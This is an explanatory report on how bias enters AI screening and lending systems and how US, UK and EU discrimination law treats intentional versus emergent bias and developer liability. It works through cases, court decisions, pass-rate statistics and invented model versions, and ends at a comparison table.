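# Intentional and Emergent Bias in AI Systems: What Each Should Make Developers Answerable For

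## What do intentional and emergent bias mean in an AI system?

An AI system is biased, in the sense that concerns discrimination law, when it systematically treats one group of people worse than another. The members of each group share a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic departure from the truth, as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST. A model can be biased in this statistical sense by making the same systematic error about everyone, while an accurate model can still reject far more people from one group than from another.

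Bias is intentional when someone who built or configured the system chose to treat a group unequally, whatever the motive. For example, an engineer might code a lower score for older applicants out of dislike, or because they believe younger staff cost less. Bias is emergent when nobody chose the unequal treatment or result, and it arose from the data, the training goal, the design or the conditions of use. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) uses "emergent" in this sense, calling discrimination by data-driven systems "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use". The "almost always" is a judgement rather than a count, and any count would miss cases in which someone hid their intent well.

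The allegations against iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, describe a clear case of intentional bias. In September 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2023) announced that the company would pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified people as a result. iTutorGroup denied the allegations, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint described only a form that asked for a date of birth and software that acted on the answer, with no mention of AI or machine learning. Many reporters nonetheless treated this as an AI case.

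The complaint also described an experiment by one of the applicants. She applied with her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later, she applied again with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. This is good evidence that the birth date made the difference, but she could not have determined from it whether an engineer had written the cut-off or a model had learned it.

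Pass rates can show that a system is biased, but not whether anyone intended the bias. Suppose one engineer subtracts ten points from the score of every applicant over 50. Another trains a model on the records of a firm that has always hired young people, and the model learns to score applicants over 50 about ten points lower. The pass rates by age could be identical. To find out whether somebody chose the gap, an investigator would need the code, the training records or the engineers' correspondence.

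### How bias gets in

The most direct way to introduce bias into software is to write a rule by hand, which the software then applies to everybody. Bias can enter systems that learn from examples in more ways. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained the learning process to the EEOC and described how discrimination can enter at each stage without anyone intending it.

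Bias can enter before any learning starts, when the developer chooses what to predict. A computer cannot calculate who is a "good employee", so the developer has to substitute something measurable, such as sales or months before quitting. Reasonable people will disagree about the measure, and each option may affect groups differently. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* describes the best-known failure of this kind, in which the company Optum built an algorithm to tell hospitals which patients would benefit from additional care and used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm vastly understated their needs. The error was in choosing to predict costs, which the algorithm may have done accurately.

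Bias can also enter through labels, the answers a model learns from. In hiring, labels often record past decisions. If an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will reproduce the pattern as if it reflected merit. Amazon had this problem with a screening tool trained on ten years of CVs. The tool marked down applicants who mentioned a women's sports team or a women's college, and according to Brookings the company scrapped it in 2017. Labels can also introduce bias in content moderation. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, cites a study of hate-speech datasets in which annotators disproportionately marked posts in Black vernacular English as offensive. Moderation models trained on those labels flagged such posts at disproportionately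 high rates.

Data can be unbalanced even when it doesn't reflect prejudice. An employer may have only a few older people in a given job, and those who excel at it may have different credentials from their younger colleagues. A model trained mostly on the younger employees will then undervalue the credentials that distinguish good older candidates. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial tools that guess a person's gender from a photo of their face. The tools made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 34% of darker-skinned women, probably because the training images included too few of them. Data that lacks detail does similar harm. A recruiter who relies on the reputation of an applicant's university, because it is easy to check, will overlook capable people from groups that attend famous universities less often.

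Bias can also enter through proxies, which are neutral-looking inputs that carry information about a protected characteristic. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model has no access to race. In the lender's data, people who shop at certain retailers, bank at certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. Those facts are predictive partly because of segregation and unequal inherited wealth, so the model reproduces a racial gap even when it works as the lender intended. Removing race from the data does not prevent this, and more accurate predictions may not either. Developers can sometimes remove the proxy instead. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was one of its best predictors, but dropped it because neighbourhoods in the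 United States divide along racial lines. Barocas and Selbst, however, saw no obvious way to decide how strongly an input must correlate with a protected characteristic before it becomes worrying.

Finally, people may use a model in a setting it was not built for. A hiring tool trained on one company's records may fail in another industry or region. A model's output can also change the setting in which it is used. When a policing model assigns more officers to a district, those officers make more arrests there. If the arrests are fed back into the model as evidence of crime, it assigns still more officers.

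Someone who wants to discriminate can use almost any of these routes on purpose, such as by searching the data for an innocent-looking proxy for race. In 2015 Barocas and Selbst considered this less pressing than unintended discrimination. They argued that employment discrimination was already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer had little to gain from such a complex and expensive disguise. They still seem right about the difficulty of proof, but the disguise is now much simpler and cheaper, because an employer can tell a language model in one sentence what sort of candidate to prefer.

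The source of a bias is harder to trace in large language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of text and their developers then train them further on how to respond. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked whether to offer each applicant a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black names, the largest being 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while the later ones favoured women or neither sex. The researchers suspect that the later stages of training caused these changes, but they examined only outputs and tested only one model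 from 2023. If they are right, a developer's attempt to correct one bias may have produced another that it did not intend.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The two experiments used different cues and only partly similar models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a developer who tested only interview decisions could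 easily miss a bias in pay.

### An older and narrower meaning of "emergent"

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias in software by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and enters the system through institutions and attitudes or through the designer's own prejudices, conscious or not. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools and from the attempt to turn human affairs into something a computer can process. For example, a booking system that spreads flights over several screens favours whichever airline its sorting method puts on the first screen.

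Friedman and Nissenbaum describe emergent bias as bias that appears only once real people use a system, usually some time after its design is finished. It can arise because society has changed or because the users differ from those the designers expected. One of their examples was the program that matched American medical graduates to hospital residencies. It served married couples badly, which mattered little until many women were studying medicine.

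The 1996 scheme uses "emergent" more narrowly than this report does. It would class the bias in Amazon's tool as preexisting, because the tool learned it from the company's past, while this report calls it emergent because nobody chose it. Schwartz and colleagues stay close to the older usage when they write that bias can enter a system purposefully or inadvertently, or emerge in use. The 1996 scheme is useful for finding the source of a problem but less useful for assigning blame, since "preexisting" covers both a bigot's hand-written rule and prejudice that entered unnoticed with the data.

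### Who makes the choices

Saying that nobody chose a bias means that none of the several organisations involved chose it. A data supplier decides whose records to collect and how to label them. The developer, the company that builds or substantially modifies the system, decides what to predict, which inputs to allow, what to test for and whether to release the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or inform decisions about people, decides where to use it, where to set the pass mark and how far to trust the score. Schwartz and colleagues place some of the most important decisions before design begins, when someone frames the problem and concludes that AI is the answer.

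Amazon filled all three roles itself. When a vendor sells to employers, the roles are split between companies. The developer may never learn whom its customers hired, and the customers may never see the training data. Configuration blurs the division further. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights describes a lawsuit over a chatbot that the vendor PERQ supplied to the landlord Harbor Group. The chatbot was configured in a way that turned away applicants with government housing vouchers. The plaintiffs sued over race because voucher holders are disproportionately Black. Somebody chose to exclude voucher holders, but it is quite possible that nobody chose to exclude people by race.

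Lawyers sort such events into four categories. In the United States, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and it requires intent. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification, and it requires no proof of intent. In British and EU law, direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, and it requires no bad motive. Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that disadvantages a group and that its user cannot justify. Intentional bias corresponds only loosely to disparate treatment and direct discrimination, as does emergent bias to disparate impact and indirect discrimination. Brookings argues that the law would regard Amazon's tool as disparate treatment because it looked for signs that an applicant was a woman and marked her down for them, although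 Amazon did not expect it to.

### One screening model in four versions

An invented product makes the differences easier to see. A developer sells a CV-screening model to many employers. The model scores each applicant, and the employers interview the people with the highest scores. It could come in any of four versions:

- Version A: an engineer codes an age cut-off, and the model rejects everyone above it.
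- Version B: the model learns from past hires, most of them young men, and scores women and older applicants lower.
- Version C: the model marks down gaps in employment, which costs points to people who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness.
- Version D: the developer tests the model before release, finds that one group passes at a clearly lower rate, and releases it unchanged.

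Version A's bias is intentional. It resembles what iTutorGroup was accused of, which was writing a rule for its own applicants, but a vendor's cut-off would affect the applicants of every customer. Version B's bias is emergent, like that of Amazon's tool, but more employers would use Version B.

The bias in Version C could be intentional or emergent. The model may have learned the penalty for gaps from old data. Or an engineer may have added it because they believed gaps signal unreliability, without thinking of mothers or intending the rule's effect on women. If the engineer wrote the same code to reduce the number of women, the bias is intentional.

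In version D, the model doesn't change between the test and the release, but the developer now knows about the bias. Something close to this happened at Upstart, a company that uses AI to decide on student loans. An independent monitor found that its model approved Black applicants at lower rates and identified changes that would narrow the gap. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Upstart declined to make them because they would reduce accuracy, though the monitor considered the loss too small to matter in practice. The bias in version D began as emergent, and the developer then chose to keep it. Brookings suggests that when a company knows of a disparity and carries on, it may be possible to infer that the company intends the result. How readily a court would draw that inference depends on how the law defines intent.

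## When does a developer intend to discriminate in law?

American law recognises two main forms of intentional discrimination. In the first, a decision-maker openly uses a protected characteristic, as the engineer in version A does with age, and the reason for using it hardly matters. In the second, a decision-maker adopts a neutral-looking rule in order to disadvantage a group, and a finding of intentional discrimination depends on that purpose. Version D, in which the developer finds a gap and releases the model anyway, doesn't clearly fit either form.

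Discrimination claims under the Constitution fail without proof of intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025). Title VII, the federal statute against discrimination at work by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, also covers disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. But people who prove only disparate impact cannot collect the damages available for disparate treatment, which is intentional. Texas goes further than Title VII, with a statute on AI that requires intent.

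### Neutral rules chosen for their effect

The test for neutral rules comes from cases about the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The clause binds governments, so a private developer cannot violate it directly, but judges have applied its concept of intent in employment cases.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force of Washington, D.C., challenged a written test of verbal skills that Black candidates failed much more often than white ones. The Supreme Court upheld the test, holding that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection solely because it affects one race more than another. Challengers must show that a purpose to discriminate caused the unequal effect, and the effect itself is only part of the evidence of that purpose.

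A year later, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977), the Supreme Court said more about the rest of the evidence. A non-profit organisation wanted to build racially integrated, low- and moderate-income homes in a suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to rezone the land. The challengers lost because they had not proved a racial motive, though they did not have to show that race was the only motive, or even the main one. The Court listed evidence that could have helped them: the size of the unequal effect, the history behind the decision, the events just before it, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time.

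For a software company, the equivalents of the *Arlington Heights* factors might be test results, earlier complaints about bias, a skipped review and the messages that staff sent each other before release. Outsiders can rarely get this evidence without a lawsuit. The factors have become more important since December 2025, when the Justice Department dropped its rules on disparate impact under Title VI, which covers organisations receiving federal money. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*, expects the government to rely on *Arlington Heights* to infer intent from unequal outcomes instead.

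The leading case on known effects concerns a Massachusetts statute that ranked every qualifying veteran ahead of all other candidates for state jobs. Helen Feeney worked for the state for twelve years and passed several competitive examinations for better posts, but each time the state ranked her below male veterans with lower scores. Fewer than 2% of the women in Massachusetts were veterans. A lower federal court struck down the preference twice, reasoning the second time that the consequences for women were too inevitable to be unintended.

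The Supreme Court disagreed in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). It accepted that the legislature had foreseen the harm to women, and that it would be "disingenuous" to call the harm unintended in that sense. But a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans, and the many men who were not veterans lost out along with the women. Weinzweig (1983) pointed out in *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* that *Feeney* was the first sex discrimination case under the clause to depend directly on the effects of a neutral statute.

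A footnote in the opinion softens the rule a little. The Court wrote that when an effect on a group is inevitable, a judge can reasonably draw a strong inference that it was desired. The inference failed in this case because the preference served a legitimate aim and the evidence indicated that the legislature had not wanted the effect.

### Intent without hostility

When a rule names the group, nobody has to look for a hidden purpose. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay about 15% more into the pension fund than its male employees, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. The statistics were correct, and the department had nothing against women. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court still found a violation of Title VII. Many women die younger than the average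 man, but they had to pay extra because women as a group live longer. The Court's test was whether the department would have treated the person differently but for her sex.

The motive in the second case was kinder still. Johnson Controls made batteries, and its workers were exposed to lead, which can harm a foetus. The company barred women from those jobs unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. It said it wanted to protect the unborn, but it let fertile men take the same jobs despite evidence that lead harms male reproduction too. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a good motive does not turn an openly discriminatory policy into a neutral one. The company therefore had to show that the job itself required the characteristic in question, which is a much stricter defence than a neutral rule would have needed, and it failed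 to do so.

A developer that adds sex to a hiring model because it improves the predictions is doing roughly what the pension fund did in *Manhart*, where accurate group averages were no defence. The engineer in version A is in the same position, whatever the reason for the cut-off. The Department of Justice's *An Overview of Intentional Discrimination* (2025), which deals with race, colour and national origin, treats both an express classification and a decision-maker's own discriminatory remarks as direct evidence of intent. British and EU law reach much the same result through their rules on direct discrimination.

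### What the iTutorGroup case settled

The age cut-offs that iTutorGroup allegedly coded would be an express classification of this sort. If the case had gone to trial, the EEOC would not have needed to prove that anybody disliked older people. When the agency announced the lawsuit, its chair at the time, Charlotte Burrows, said that an employer remains responsible "even when technology automates the discrimination" (EEOC, 2022).

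The alleged rule also classified by sex, since its cut-off was five years lower for women. The agency sued only under the federal age discrimination statute, but the consent decree that ended the case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023), bars the company from screening applicants by sex as well as age, and from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. The $365,000 settlement comes to at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant.

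One applicant revealed the alleged rule by experimenting with her birth date, but no court decided whether the allegations were true, and the decree contains no admission. iTutorGroup argued that its tutors were independent contractors, not employees, which would have put them outside the statute. The parties planned to exchange evidence on that question first and on the rejected applicants second, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. They settled before the court had scheduled the second stage. So even in the clearest AI case of alleged intentional bias, there is no public finding about who wrote the cut-offs or why.

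### Knowing about a gap and releasing the model anyway

Suppose the developer in version D finds that 45% of men and 30% of women pass its screen. The developer could retrain the model but releases it unchanged. Leaving aside whether employment law covers a vendor, does the developer intend women to fail more often?

On a straightforward reading of *Feeney*, a developer does not intend to discriminate if it foresees a model's unequal effect, as Massachusetts foresaw the effect of its law, but releases the model to meet a deadline or preserve accuracy. A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to an employer in *AFSCME v. State of Washington* (1985). A study commissioned by the state had found that it paid about 20% less for jobs held mostly by women than for jobs of comparable worth held mostly by men, but the state kept paying market rates for years. The court held that this was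 not disparate treatment, because the employees had not shown that the state chose market rates because of their effect on women. It also refused to adopt a rule that would penalise an employer for commissioning such a study.

The best practical argument for keeping knowledge and intent separate is that careful developers would otherwise be worse off than careless ones. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, observes in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that nearly every job qualification or hiring process affects some group more than another. If knowing about a gap were enough for intent, any company that measured its results would risk becoming an intentional discriminator. The category of disparate impact would also have little left to cover, at least among companies that keep statistics.

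Other areas of law can hold people liable for results they did not want. In American tort law, people intend a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow, even if they would rather it didn't. Schools that receive federal money can be liable for sex discrimination when they know that one student is severely harassing another and respond with deliberate indifference, as the Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999). The case is comparable to version D in that the school never wanted the harassment, but the harasser was acting because of the victim's sex, and there may be no such person behind a gap that a model learned from data.

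Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented in *Feeney* with one colleague, argued that the burden of proof should shift to the state when a neutral rule has such a lopsided and foreseeable effect. The state would then have to show that sex played no part in choosing the rule. Applied to version D, this approach would make the developer explain its choice without treating every known gap as deliberate. It is not the law, but it seems a sensible compromise because the developer has the records.

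Under the majority's test, version D could still become intentional discrimination. The word "reaffirmed" means a bias can start by accident and become intentional later, if the developer keeps it because of whom it harms. A weak explanation for keeping it would also count as evidence of intent. Upstart acted "in spite of" the gap in its lending model if it sincerely believed that narrowing the gap would reduce accuracy too much. But if a developer refuses to close a gap when doing so has no real drawback, a judge might start to doubt its stated reason.

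The most telling evidence might be how the developer treats other gaps between groups. If it retrains models that disadvantage men but not models that disadvantage women, the sex of the disadvantaged group explains the decision, which is very close to what "because of" means. A developer that tolerated similar gaps in both directions would have a much stronger defense.

### Choosing not to know

Where the law requires knowledge, a developer who avoids testing for bias can still be treated as knowing about it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who cancels a bias test after reading an engineer's warning that the model seems to reject women might well meet this standard, but a start-up that never thought of testing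 would not.

But deliberate ignorance only substitutes for knowledge, and under *Feeney* knowledge is not enough to prove discriminatory purpose. The manager who cancelled the test is therefore in no worse a legal position than the developer in version D who ran it. The cancellation may still help to prove purpose. If the company tests every other model before release, skipping this one is a departure from normal procedure of the kind listed in *Arlington Heights*. However, the manager may have acted out of impatience or fear of a lawsuit rather than a wish to exclude women.

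Developers' claims of ignorance are also becoming less believable. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) argues that disparities are easier to expose when an algorithm makes the decisions. Some vendors never receive data on applicants' race or sex, but they can still test a model by varying the applicants' names, as Gao and colleagues did.

### Whose intent counts

Hundreds of people may work on a model, and they may want different things. Courts have faced the same problem with legislatures and village boards. In *Feeney*, the Court looked at the whole series of legislative actions that had created and extended the preference. For a company, a court would most naturally look at the particular decision that produced the bias, such as approving an input or a release, and at the people who made it.

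A biased employee may be several steps away from that decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), an army reservist lost a hospital job after two supervisors who resented his military service gave damaging reports about him. The executive who dismissed him did not share their hostility. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable if a supervisor's act was motivated by the prohibited bias, was intended to cause the dismissal and was a proximate cause of it. The same reasoning could cover an engineer who adds a penalty for employment gaps to keep women out, and whose manager approves the code without knowing why the penalty is there. But the Court did not decide whether an employer is liable when the biased person is a co-worker rather than a supervisor, and most engineers are not supervisors.

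Knowledge can be scattered in a similar way. One analyst knows that the model in version C penalises employment gaps, another knows that mothers have more of them, and the manager who approves the release knows neither. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew, so that the bank could not escape liability by dividing information among departments. This helps where liability depends on what a company knew, but it doesn't help much under *Feeney*, because combining the knowledge of people who meant no harm doesn't create a purpose that none of them had.

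For reasons like these, Banks and colleagues call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" when applied to developing or deploying AI. They stress that complex systems are too opaque for anyone to infer from the output what a human intended. Their argument is persuasive for version B, in which the model learned its bias from past hires, but too strong for version A, where the intent is written in the code, and for an employer who explicitly tells a language model to prefer young men.

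Banks and colleagues say that AI systems have no intent. They quote Chiraag Bains of Brookings, who argues that intent is an expression of will, which people ascribe only to human beings. Even if a model could have intent, it has no legal personality and cannot pay damages, so a court would still have to find a person or company to hold responsible.

The law may not need to consider the model's intent. The test in *Manhart* compares how an employer treats a person with how it would have treated the same person of the other sex. An experimenter can make that comparison on a model without any theory of its mind, much as Keita and colleagues did with their paired CVs. If the score changes with sex alone, there is an argument for disparate treatment even though nobody chose the difference. The argument is weakened by the fact that the managers in *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls* had adopted their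 classifications knowingly. Neither decision settles what a court should do when a model has learned to classify by sex and nobody at the company is aware of it. But a developer that runs the experiment, sees the scores change with sex and releases the model anyway can no longer claim ignorance. Its position is weaker than that of a developer that has seen only unequal pass rates, because it has knowingly kept a classification by sex rather than a neutral rule with an unequal effect.

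## How can a biased result be unlawful without intent?

Women whom version B rejects would probably lose a claim that depended on *Feeney*, because nobody at the developer wanted the model to prefer men. In a disparate impact claim, they would challenge the result. The employer would have to justify the practice that caused it, and the women could still win by identifying another practice that would serve the same purpose with less harm. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer that hires only people at least six feet tall for its stockroom, a rule that excludes far more women than men. The employer might say that its staff have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants might reply that it could buy step stools.

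### From *Griggs* to *Inclusive Communities*

The Supreme Court first accepted a discrimination claim that did not require proof of intent in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company's Dan River power station in North Carolina had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. On that day, it began to require new employees outside the labour department to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of them would have failed. White applicants met these requirements far more often than Black applicants, who had received an inferior education in segregated schools.

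The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, though the timing looks suspicious. The company also paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but still ruled unanimously against the company. White employees without diplomas had continued to do their jobs well and win promotions, and the company had never properly studied whether its requirements predicted performance. Title VII allowed professionally developed ability tests, but the Court accepted the EEOC's view that this meant tests related to the job, and wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

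Some supporters of the doctrine see it as a way to catch people who hide their motives, as Duke Power may have done. Others see it as a way to remove needless barriers, regardless of who created them or why. Only the second justification clearly covers version B, where there is no hidden motive. The Office of Legal Counsel now favours a narrower reading of Title VII that is closer to the first.

The Court made these claims much harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Two companies ran salmon canneries in Alaska, where Filipino and Alaska Native workers did most of the unskilled work on the canning lines and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs. The two groups slept and ate in separate buildings. Five of the nine justices held that comparing the two workforces did not establish a disparate impact, because many of the line workers had never sought the other jobs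 and many qualified people worked elsewhere. The claimants had to identify the specific practices that caused the imbalance. The companies only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the claimants then had to persuade the judge that it failed.

Congress reversed part of this ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. Claimants must still identify a particular practice, but the employer must now prove its justification. Congress did not make the same change to the federal age discrimination statute. An employer facing a disparate impact claim under that statute need only prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimants cannot win by proposing a better alternative. Two federal appeals courts have refused to let job applicants bring such claims at all. Version B's older applicants are therefore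 in a weaker legal position than its female applicants, although the same model rejected both groups for much the same reason.

In 2015 the Court extended the doctrine to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. A non-profit organisation in Dallas complained that the state had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black city neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But it required "robust causality", so that defendants would not be liable for disparities they did not create.

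A developer might rely on that phrase to argue that society, not its model, created the gap between groups, but the same argument would have excused Duke Power in *Griggs*. Segregated schools had created the gap there, and the company was still liable for adopting a requirement that turned unequal schooling into unequal jobs.

### A practice that causes a disparity

At the first step, the claimants have to prove that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity. For a CV-screening model, the obvious practice is the screen. The 1991 Act lets claimants treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, which should help when a model combines hundreds of inputs. The employer cannot excuse a biased screen by hiring enough extra women at a later stage to balance the final total.

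Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that uses version B, and 300 of the men and 210 of the women pass. The pass rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 indicates a substantial disparity, so version B fails the rule.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, and a handful of applicants can produce a large gap by luck. A significance test deals with this by working out how often chance would produce such a gap if the screen really passed men and women at the same rate. The best estimate of that common rate is 510 out of 2,000, or 25.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two pass rates would typically vary by luck, is then:

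√(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0195

The actual difference is 0.09. Dividing it by the standard error gives a z-score of about 4.6. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about four times in a million. According to Bains, courts typically look for a probability below 5%, which corresponds to a z-score of about 1.96.

At a smaller employer, 50 men and 50 women might apply, and 15 men and 10 women might pass. The ratio is 0.67, which is worse than before, but z is only about 1.15. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four, and if two more women had passed, the screen would have satisfied the four-fifths rule.

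The two tests can also disagree the other way round. Say a vendor's model screens 100,000 men and 100,000 women across all its customers, and passes 30% of the men and 29% of the women. The ratio is 0.97, which passes easily, but z is about 4.9, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. A judge might call the gap too small to matter, although 1,000 fewer women than men pass. Widely used models will often produce results like this, because with enough applicants almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

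Both tests also depend on comparing the right people. If the job lawfully required a licence that all of the men but only 700 of the women held, the pass rate among qualified women would be 210 out of 700, or 30%, the same as for the men.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, as the law firm NT Lakis notes in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) argue that computer scientists give it far too much weight and often equate disparate impact with unequal outcomes, ignoring the later steps. They also say the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but that decision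 came seven years before the guidelines.

The guidelines may not last much longer. The federal government's personnel office removed them from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC scheduled the repeal of their interpretive parts for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Repeal would not change the text of Title VII, and judges could still use significance tests, which never depended on the guidelines.

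### A practice the employer needs

The employer must then prove that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", in the words of the statute, which the Court quoted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) asks more simply of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

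Employers usually respond with a validation study. They may show that a test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist, or that people with higher scores go on to perform better. A developer would normally choose the second method for a CV-screening model, since reading a CV does not sample the job itself. The strength of the evidence then depends on how performance is measured. If version B's developer shows that the model's scores match past managers' decisions, it has shown only that the model imitates those managers, who may have been wrong about women. A link between scores and later sales would be much better evidence.

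Neither Congress nor the courts have settled how necessary a practice must be to count as a business necessity. The majority in *Wards Cove* required only that a practice serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". Congress rejected that approach in 1991 but did not define business necessity. It referred the courts back to *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*, which had used several different phrases for the standard.

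British and EU law are stricter with the employer here. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer whose neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU test goes back to *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), in which a German department store had made it harder for part-time staff, most of them women, to qualify for its pension scheme. The European Court of Justice held that such a policy must meet a real business need and be appropriate and necessary for meeting it.

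Under British law, a policy is not necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. The employer must therefore address alternatives in its defence, whereas American claimants have to find one and prove that it works. British judges also weigh the employer's need against the harm to the group, so a rule that is useful to the business can still fail if it harms the group too much.

British claimants also don't have to explain why a test disadvantages them. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a civil service promotion test that ethnic-minority and older candidates passed much less often than others, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to prove only the disadvantage and its connection with the test. This rule helps anyone challenging a model that its developer cannot explain.

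### An alternative that does less harm

An American employer that proves business necessity can still lose if the claimants show that it refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs. An employer can hardly refuse an alternative that nobody offered, and the statute does not make clear whether offering one for the first time in court is enough. The lender Upstart would have had more trouble than most companies arguing that it had not refused, since it had turned down its monitor's suggestions.

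It is also unclear how effective the alternative has to be. *Wards Cove* required it to be equally effective. The 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The Court had earlier referred more loosely to another test that would "also serve" the employer's interest. Employers have reason to prefer the stricter wording, because they could use it to reject an alternative that is slightly less accurate.

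When managers make the decisions, claimants often have few alternatives to propose, because nobody can redesign how a manager thinks. But in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the law professors Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler point out that when a model is used, an expert can remove an input that correlates with race, retrain the model on more representative data, or substitute a simpler one, and then measure what changes.

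Suppose an expert retrains version B and runs the new model on the same 2,000 applicants. This time 295 men and 265 women pass, which gives a ratio of 0.90 and a z-score of about 1.5. Suppose also that 280 of the men and 280 of the women who applied would have done the job well. The two models could then compare as follows.

| | Version B | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 300 | 295 |
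| Women who pass | 210 | 265 |
| Suitable men rejected | 80 | 85 |
| Unsuitable men passed | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable women rejected | 140 | 110 |
| Unsuitable women passed | 70 | 95 |
| Total mistakes | 390 | 390 |

Both models classify 80.5% of the applicants correctly, but they make mistakes about different people. Most of Version B's mistakes about women are rejections of good applicants, while the alternative spreads its mistakes more evenly.

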